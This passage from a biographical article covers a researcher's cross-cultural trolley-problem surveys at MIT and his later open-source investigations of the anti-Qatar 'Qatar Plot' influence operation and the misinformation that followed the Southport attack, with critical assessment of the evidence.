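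In his other large project at MIT, Dsouza returned to the original trolley problem. Visitors to the Moral Machine's Classic mode, which opened in June 2017, saw three versions of the problem in random order and were asked, "What should the man in blue do?" In each, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless the man acts, but his action will kill one other person.

| Variant | What the man can do | Role of the one death | Force against the person | Average share who would act |
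|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Divert the boxcar to a side track where one person stands | Side effect | No | 81% |
| Loop | Divert it to a side track that loops back towards the five, where one person's body stops it | Means of saving the five, though many people find this unclear | No | 72% |
| Footbridge | Push a large person off a bridge into its path | Means of saving the five | Yes | 51% |

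The variants separate two things that might make a sacrifice seem wrong, using a death as a means and using physical force. According to the principle of double effect, it can be permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to one's goal. Switch and Loop differ in whether the death is a means, and in little else. Footbridge adds physical force, but it also brings the man close to his victim, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of force.

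The percentages come from *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Dsouza was the second of five authors. They used answers from 70,000 people up to March 2019, including only visitors who had completed all three scenarios and only countries with at least 200 such visitors. In all 42 countries, people were most willing to act in Switch, less willing in Loop and least willing in Footbridge.

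Earlier studies had already found the large gap between Switch and Footbridge in at least 30 countries. The smaller gap between Switch and Loop was less certain. The Many Labs 2 project had tested for it in 19 countries and found a significant difference in 11, often with fewer than 150 people per scenario. In the new data, the gap between Switch and Loop varied little among the countries with the most respondents. The gap between Loop and Footbridge was about twice as large and differed much more between countries, which suggests that culture has a stronger influence on how people judge the push.

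Awad and colleagues infer that the shared ordering comes from basic mental processes rather than local norms. Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, object that Awad and colleagues give no evidence for this explanation, but add that a later study in 45 countries had broadly consistent results. The sample is another reason for caution about the word "universal". None of the 42 countries is African or Arab, although the site was available in Arabic. Among the roughly 20,000 people who filled in the optional survey, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. If the site drew similar people everywhere, countries would look more alike than they are.

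Overall approval varied more than the ordering. People in China and Japan were much less willing than people in the United States to sacrifice one person. But approval in China and Japan was near the lowest in the East, and US approval was near the highest in the West, so studies that compare only these countries exaggerate the difference between the two regions.

To explain the variation, Awad and colleagues looked at relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. Other research had found that people trust someone less for endorsing a sacrifice in trolley problems. The argument is that where friends are hard to replace, people have more to lose from an opinion that puts friends off, so they may avoid voicing it or even holding it. The correlation between relational mobility and willingness to act was 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop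 and 0.64 for Footbridge. It held after controlling for individualism, national income and religiosity.

These correlations are strong, but they come from only 23 countries, because nobody had measured relational mobility in the others. Asian countries account for most of the pattern, and judging by the reported p-values, there were only six of them. For Loop, the 95% confidence interval in Asia runs from 0.05 to 0.98, which is compatible with almost any positive relationship. The theory could also support the opposite prediction. Awad and colleagues note that people with many possible friends might have to compete harder for them, and so feel more pressure to seem trustworthy.

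More generally, a correlation between countries is weak evidence of cause. Any other trait that varies with relational mobility could produce it, including who visits such a website in each country. Neighbouring countries also tend to share history, religion and customs, so 23 countries are not 23 independent tests. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, reviewed 100 highly cited studies and found that few accounted for this problem, which makes false positives more likely. Their simulations suggest that most of the usual remedies are not enough.

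The same three researchers had already reanalysed the trolley data in 2020, this time including countries with fewer than 200 participants. Relational mobility no longer predicted answers to Switch and Loop, but it predicted those to Footbridge more strongly. In *Reply to Claessens et al.* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues accepted that this might be right. Every experiment they knew of in which a sacrifice damaged a person's reputation had included Footbridge or a similar dilemma, and two that used only Switch had found no such damage. But they did not know what else could explain why countries differ on Switch and Loop if relational mobility matters only for Footbridge.

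Jiang and Harvey found such a difference. Their Chinese participants were less willing than their English ones to flip the switch, which they attribute to greater concern about what other people would think. Their explanation gives reputation a role in the same case where the reanalysis had found none.

### The master's thesis

Dsouza submitted his MIT master's thesis, *Crowdsourcing moral psychology*, in February 2021, with Andrew Lippman as his adviser. It addresses a problem with earlier comparisons between cultures. Researchers had put moral dilemmas to people ranging from villagers in tribal settlements to residents of large cities, but had rewritten the scenarios for different groups, so differences in the answers could reflect either the groups' values or the wording.

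His solution was a single survey with the same scenarios and framing for everyone. Dsouza writes that he "built and deployed" the survey tool in ten languages, modeled on the Moral Machine. He concludes that people across populations distinguish between the three variants and rank them in the same order.

The thesis and the PNAS paper almost certainly draw on largely or entirely the same data. Both describe a trolley survey in ten languages, modelled on or part of the Moral Machine, with the same three variants and the same main result. The site was still collecting answers after March 2019, so the thesis may include later ones. Either way, it is not an independent replication of the 42-country study. It is more useful as evidence of Dsouza's part in that work, because he says in it that he built the survey tool.

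A common survey makes countries easier to compare, but an online survey in ten languages leaves out most people who are unfamiliar with railway switches. Researchers who rewrote the dilemmas often did so to reach those people. Respondents may also understand the same wording differently, even with the careful translation and back-translation that the team used.

### What surveys can contribute to policy

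In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, published in March 2020 with Dsouza as second author, Awad and colleagues argue that experts should write the rules for self-driving cars, rather than the public by referendum. The experts would use surveys only to learn where to expect resistance. This gives public opinion a much smaller role than the voting-based system did three years earlier.

The article allows one exception, in which public preferences break a tie when experts cannot agree. Those preferences would then decide the most contested cases, so the Moral Machine's skewed sample would matter a great deal.

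Another objection is that people do not act as they say they would. Awad and colleagues reply that this matters less for self-driving cars than for human drivers, because engineers can program a car to do what people judge best when they have time to think. That may be better than what a frightened driver does in a split second. The reply is sound but incomplete, since considered judgments also depend on how the question is asked, as the gap between people's answers to the site's dilemmas and to its sliders shows.

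The article also describes a more realistic version of the problem. Suppose conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. Two programs for self-driving cars would each cut the total to 20 deaths, with 15 passengers and five cyclists killed under one program, and one passenger and 19 cyclists under the other. Small decisions about how much room to give a cyclist, repeated over millions of miles, could produce either result. Awad and colleagues present the website's all-or-nothing dilemmas only as a starting point for research on such questions.

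### Other work and affiliation at MIT

Dsouza also worked on the Disobedience Award, a Media Lab prize for people who break rules or norms responsibly for the public good. His biography on a website he shares with Jones lists it among his projects but does not describe his role.

The MIT Media Lab lists Dsouza as a former research assistant in Viral Communications, Lippman's group, but his CV at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development mentions only Scalable Cooperation. He probably changed groups when Rahwan left. By January 2020 Rahwan had a post at the Max Planck Institute in Berlin, and a year later Lippman was supervising Dsouza's thesis. The Media Lab profile also lists a newer interest in how disinformation and political polarisation affect each other and what this means for social media platforms' policies.

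## Investigating covert influence operations, 2021 to 2026

After finishing his MIT thesis in 2021, Dsouza made disinformation his main subject. He took up open-source intelligence (OSINT), investigation using only publicly available material, such as posts, advert libraries and domain records. He uses it to study influence operations, which are organised attempts to shift public opinion, usually while hiding who is behind them.

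Dsouza trained with Digital Sherlocks, a programme run by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), and took a Tactical Tech course on the influence industry in elections, according to the biography on the website he shares with Jones. By September 2025 he was a consultant in London, specialising in disinformation and covert influence operations. He was also a visiting researcher at the Max Planck Institute's Center for Humans and Machines, according to an announcement of a talk he gave for BCS, the British professional body for computing. The announcement of his November 2024 seminar at the same centre lists neither role, so he may have taken them up in between. The latest dated description, the Secular Student Alliance's notice for a January 2026 webinar, *Exposing and Mitigating Online Mass Manipulation*, still lists both.

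### The Qatar Plot

In February 2024 Dsouza noticed Facebook adverts that kept reappearing and seemed meant to shame Qatar. He began to archive them and look for similar material elsewhere, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's announcement of his seminar, *Finding and Losing The Plot* (2024). He then contacted Marc Owen Jones, a researcher in Doha who studies disinformation in the Middle East. They spent about five months on the case and published their report in July. They called the operation the Qatar Plot, a name one of its own campaigns had used.

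The campaigns looked unrelated at first. Chopra (2024), in *Shadow campaign*, an AFP news report, explains that the investigators connected them through overlaps in how they distributed content, who sponsored their adverts and who hosted their websites. Facebook's public ad library linked some of the pages to LT Media, a marketing business in Vietnam. Jones (2024), in *The Qatar Plot*, an opinion article for Al Jazeera, reports that the investigators eventually counted 978 adverts on 25 campaign pages, supported by 44 disposable "burner" accounts that hid the real sponsor.

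Two of the websites also appeared in offline advertising. "Shame on Qatar", which called for a boycott of Qatari-owned businesses such as Harrods and the football club Paris Saint-Germain, appeared in an advert at the Conservative Political Action Conference in the United States. "It's In Your Hands" criticised Sheikha Moza bint Nasser, the mother of Qatar's emir, for failing to secure the release of Israeli hostages held by Hamas. Its logo appeared on a billboard in Times Square. The site also linked to a Change.org petition attributed to John Anderson, president of "Citizens of Humans Lives". Thousands of people signed it, but the investigators concluded that both the man and the organisation were invented.

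The operation also used X, Telegram, YouTube and TikTok. Nine accounts, often working together, vandalised at least 47 pages on Wikimedia sites such as Wikipedia, according to Byline Times' *Disinformation Campaign on Social Media Reached More Than 40 Million People* (2024).

Activity began in Lebanon in late 2023, with slogans against war. Byline Times describes two later waves of adverts. The first, from January to March 2024, targeted France, Britain, the United States and Saudi Arabia. The second, in May and June, targeted France again, along with Belgium, Germany, Sweden, Croatia and Malta, around the time of the European Parliament elections. Jones adds Spain to the list.

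The message also changed. Early adverts dealt with the hostages, secularism and Qatar's alleged support for terrorism. Later pages had names such as "Save Europe" and "Europe First", and accused Qatar of organising a Muslim takeover of the continent. This was a version of the "Great Replacement", a conspiracy theory in which elites deliberately replace white Europeans with migrants. In a panel discussion transcribed in the Middle East Council on Global Affairs' *Digital Deception* (2024), Dsouza suggested that the operators grew bolder as nobody exposed them. They may also have expected the anti-immigrant message to work better during an election campaign.

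Much of the AI-generated material was not made to look real. One set of cartoons showed Qatari "krakens" attacking the European Union, and another image showed Big Ben bowing to a caricature. At least one video had an AI narrator. Middle East Eye's *Smear campaign targeted Qatar with deepfake videos and ads* (2024) also describes a fake video in which Sheikha Moza appeared to admit having supported Hamas and to apologise. This may be the "cheap fake" that Dsouza mentioned, in which a false audio track was laid over a speech.

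### Meta's account of the network

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, described the same network in its *Adversarial Threat Report* in August 2024 (Franklin, Torrey and colleagues, 2024). Meta's team had access to the company's internal records, while Dsouza and Jones could see only what the platforms made public.

| | Dsouza and Jones | Franklin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 25 campaign pages, 44 burner accounts | 65 pages, 112 accounts |
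| Instagram | Nothing found | 49 accounts, with no followers |
| Advert spending | About $100,000 to $270,000, depending on the published estimate | About $1.2 million |
| Countries | France, Britain, the US, Lebanon, Saudi Arabia and six more EU countries | Mainly Lebanon, the US, Britain and France; also Saudi Arabia and Qatar |
| Main message | Hostility to Qatar, Muslims and immigrants | Criticism of Qatar |
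| Operator | LT Media, as a proxy | LT Media, probably for customers |
| Who paid | Unknown | Not identified |

The two accounts agree that a covert network attacked Qatar in several countries and that a Vietnamese company ran it on Facebook. They differ most on how much was spent. Meta's figure is more than four times the highest estimate from Dsouza and Jones, who described their estimate as conservative. Byline Times attributes the gap partly to the ad library, where information can disappear.

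Dsouza responded to Meta's figure by calling the operation one of the largest in Meta's history, "if not one of the top five". It ranks fifth by advert spending in *META CIB & Threat Dashboard*, an online database of Meta's published takedowns from 2018 to 2025. The biggest spender, an operation run by an American public relations firm in Latin America, spent about $3.6 million. However, the database has spending figures for only 156 of its 214 operations.

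Dsouza and Jones both criticised Meta for leaving the anti-Muslim content out of its report. The report, by Franklin and colleagues, mentions criticism of Shia Islam and appeals to French secularism, but not immigration or claims of a Muslim takeover. This may be partly because Meta judges such networks by deceptive behaviour, whatever they post. That policy doesn't explain why the report also leaves out Belgium, which received some of the most xenophobic adverts.

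It is also unclear when Meta stopped the operation. A spokesperson told AFP in early July that the company had removed the network nearly two months before, around mid-May, but Dsouza and Jones recorded adverts into June. Either Meta missed part of the network or the operators came back. They may well have come back, since Dsouza said one of the proxies advertised a service for restoring suspended Facebook pages and used it on pages from this operation.

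Meta credits its own investigation with the discovery, helped by "numerous public reports" that it does not name. Its findings are therefore not fully independent of outside research, but they are the best available check on LT Media's role because Meta has internal records.

### Who was behind it

Investigators have traced the campaign only as far as LT Media. A representative told AFP that he had not run the campaign or known about it, and had only sold pages to unknown customers through Telegram. He also said that hackers had taken over his Facebook business account, although he had posted tutorials on getting around Facebook's restrictions. Franklin and colleagues found that the company offered to run fake accounts and evade detection, and Meta demanded that it stop. Neither investigation identified a customer.

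The American evidence was also inconclusive. Katrina Lantos Swett, a campaigner for religious freedom, had posed with a poster from a similar campaign. Her spokeswoman told AFP that the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore had asked her to promote it, and that they did not know who had organised the campaign. Moore stopped replying when AFP asked him about this. None of this shows that either Lantos Swett or Moore ran or paid for the operation.

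Jones has pointed to similarities with a campaign by Stoic, an Israeli marketing firm that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs hired to influence North American opinion. Similar messages are poor evidence of a common sponsor, because several governments and movements have reasons to attack Qatar. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and other neighbours blockaded the country from 2017 to 2021. DFRLab's *Inauthentic X accounts targeted American and Canadian politicians amid student protests* (2024) examines another anti-Qatar network, which promoted websites linked to Stoic, and describes it as separate from the operation that Dsouza and Jones exposed.

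Jones was an associate professor at Qatar's Hamad bin Khalifa University before moving to Northwestern University in Qatar. He was also a fellow of the Middle East Council on Global Affairs, the Doha institute that hosted the September 2024 panel. When an audience member asked who had funded the report, Jones said "no one funded it", and Dsouza said he had worked on it because he was "miffed". Jones added that people rarely ask such questions of American researchers who study Russian operations against their own country.

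Even so, this is a reasonable question to ask of anyone who works in the country under attack. The answer matters less for the central facts, which Meta confirmed, because the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate a failure of its own platform. It matters more for claims Meta did not confirm, including Jones's view that the operation helped the far right in that summer's elections.

### Misinformation after Southport

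On 29 July 2024, about three weeks after AFP exposed the operation, a 17-year-old fatally stabbed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Within nine hours, a false story that the attacker was a recently arrived asylum seeker with an Arabic name had reached millions of people. The attacker was born in Britain. Over the following days, rioters attacked mosques, immigrants' businesses and housing for asylum seekers.

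The Southport attack took place at about 11:45. In *How Platform Design Amplified Misinformation in the Southport Attack Aftermath*, Dsouza says six kinds of actor played a part in amplifying the misinformation that followed.

| Dsouza's label | Actor | Time | Part played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The Qatar Plot | Months earlier | Ran anti-Muslim adverts in Britain |
| Influencer | Europe Invasion, a large X account | Within two hours | Called the attacker a "Muslim immigrant" without a source |
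| Accuser | A LinkedIn user | About three hours later | Hinted at being a witness and said the attacker was a migrant |
| Regurgitator | UPUK News, a small account | 16:23 | Presented the LinkedIn claim as confirmed |
| Circulator | An X user | Shortly before 17:00 | Added a false name and an arrival by boat |
| Legitimiser | Channel3 Now, a supposed news site | 18:01 | Turned the story into a news article |

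The timestamps and repeated wording are good evidence of how the story spread. UPUK News posted text that matched a slightly earlier post from a bigger account, adding hashtags that helped people find it. On another occasion it had copied a typing error, which suggests that it reposted automatically. The X user who added the name said that others had posted it first, but could point only to later posts.

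Dsouza and Jones knew of the X account Europe Invasion because the Qatar Plot had reused its content. They found that the account had once posted in Turkish to attract engagement, before someone deleted its old posts and renamed it. Journalists at the Swedish broadcaster SVT later traced it and a partner account to a Turkish couple in Dubai. Europe Invasion earned a share of X's advertising revenue, so its owners could profit from outrage regardless of their own beliefs.

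Channel3 Now also carried many adverts. Dsouza found that it used Ezoic, a company whose products include an AI tool for writing articles, and he suspects that the site used this tool to publish so quickly. Another firm, Valent, confirmed the link to Ezoic, but that doesn't prove that AI wrote the article. A person could have assembled it in an hour from posts already online.

Unlike the others in this list, the Qatar Plot spread no claims about the attack, and Dsouza considers it highly unlikely that its operators planned for anything of the kind. He includes it because he thinks its adverts had helped to sustain hostility. Showing this would require evidence that the adverts changed what people thought or did.

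### Reach and influence

The investigators estimated that the operation reached at least 41,074,052 people on Facebook, about 6.5 million of them in Britain. Such an exact number looks like a sum of the ad library's figures for individual adverts, in which case it may count someone more than once if they saw several adverts. Reach also means only that an advert appeared on someone's screen. Franklin and colleagues report that only 38,000 accounts followed any of the network's Facebook pages, so nearly all of its audience came through paid adverts.

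The evidence of an effect on opinion is thin. Dsouza and Jones examined more than 400 comments on a "Save Europe" advert in Britain and found many that were anti-Muslim or endorsed the Great Replacement theory. Middle East Eye reports this as a finding that the campaign led to polarisation, but the comments are only the responses of a small, self-selected group. Facebook probably showed the advert to people likely to engage with it, and many of them may have held these views already. Testing for an effect would require comparing people who saw the advert with similar people who did not.

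Franklin and colleagues urge the same caution about Russian operations. They write that the presence of such a campaign does not prove that it has influence, and that overstating its effect risks undermining trust in institutions.

The lack of evidence for mass persuasion doesn't rule out harm, since a small number of people who are already angry can start a riot. A false report about a particular crime may also differ from general propaganda by giving such people someone to blame and a place to go.

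### What Dsouza wants to change

Dsouza's main complaint about platforms is that information disappears when investigators most need it. When Facebook removed an advert, it also removed details of the sponsor. In other cases the advert library named a sponsor without linking to the account, so operators could hide behind a disposable page with a common name. At the Middle East Council on Global Affairs panel, he argued that outsiders should be able to trace rule-breaking adverts in particular.

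In his article on Southport, Dsouza calls for platforms to release more current and historical data without high prices or bureaucratic obstacles, and to be especially open about accounts through which money moves. If they refuse, he thinks governments should obtain the data and make it available as critical infrastructure. He also proposes a public dashboard on major incidents, listing what the authorities know, what they don't know and when they expect to say more. In Southport, the attacker's age delayed the release of his name, which allowed a false name to spread.

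The case for keeping sponsor records is strong, and the Qatar Plot supports it, because two experienced investigators watched the adverts for months and still missed most of the spending. But better records might not have revealed who paid. Meta knew that most of the money arrived in Vietnamese dong and that LT Media was involved, yet it named no customer. A sponsor who pays a middleman outside the platform leaves no record on it, so regulators would also need powers to trace payments through banks and contractors. Wider disclosure could also expose dissidents and whistleblowers, who, like propagandists, sometimes need anonymous accounts to avoid being identified.

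Dsouza suggests giving ordinary users something like a nutrition label for accounts. Anyone about to follow Europe Invasion, for example, would see a warning that the account had changed its name several times and deleted its old posts. People also change names for innocent reasons, so the warning would be a reason to look further, not proof of manipulation. He would also like services to work together so that users could choose their own feeds and have independent tools check those feeds for manipulation. His September 2025 talk at BCS included a demonstration of basic tools for examining suspicious material, and his January 2026 webinar covered public media literacy.

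Dsouza's examples of AI use mostly involve cheaper and faster production. He found AI-generated xenophobic images made from the same templates for Turkish and British audiences, and accounts run from India that copied political content in bulk. Franklin and colleagues similarly concluded that AI had brought only "incremental" gains to the operations they studied in 2024 and had not stopped Meta from disrupting them. Dsouza is more worried about operations that nobody disrupts. An operator who can fill a news site or a feed at almost no cost can succeed even if most of it is ignored, as long as one false story spreads in the hours before the facts are known.
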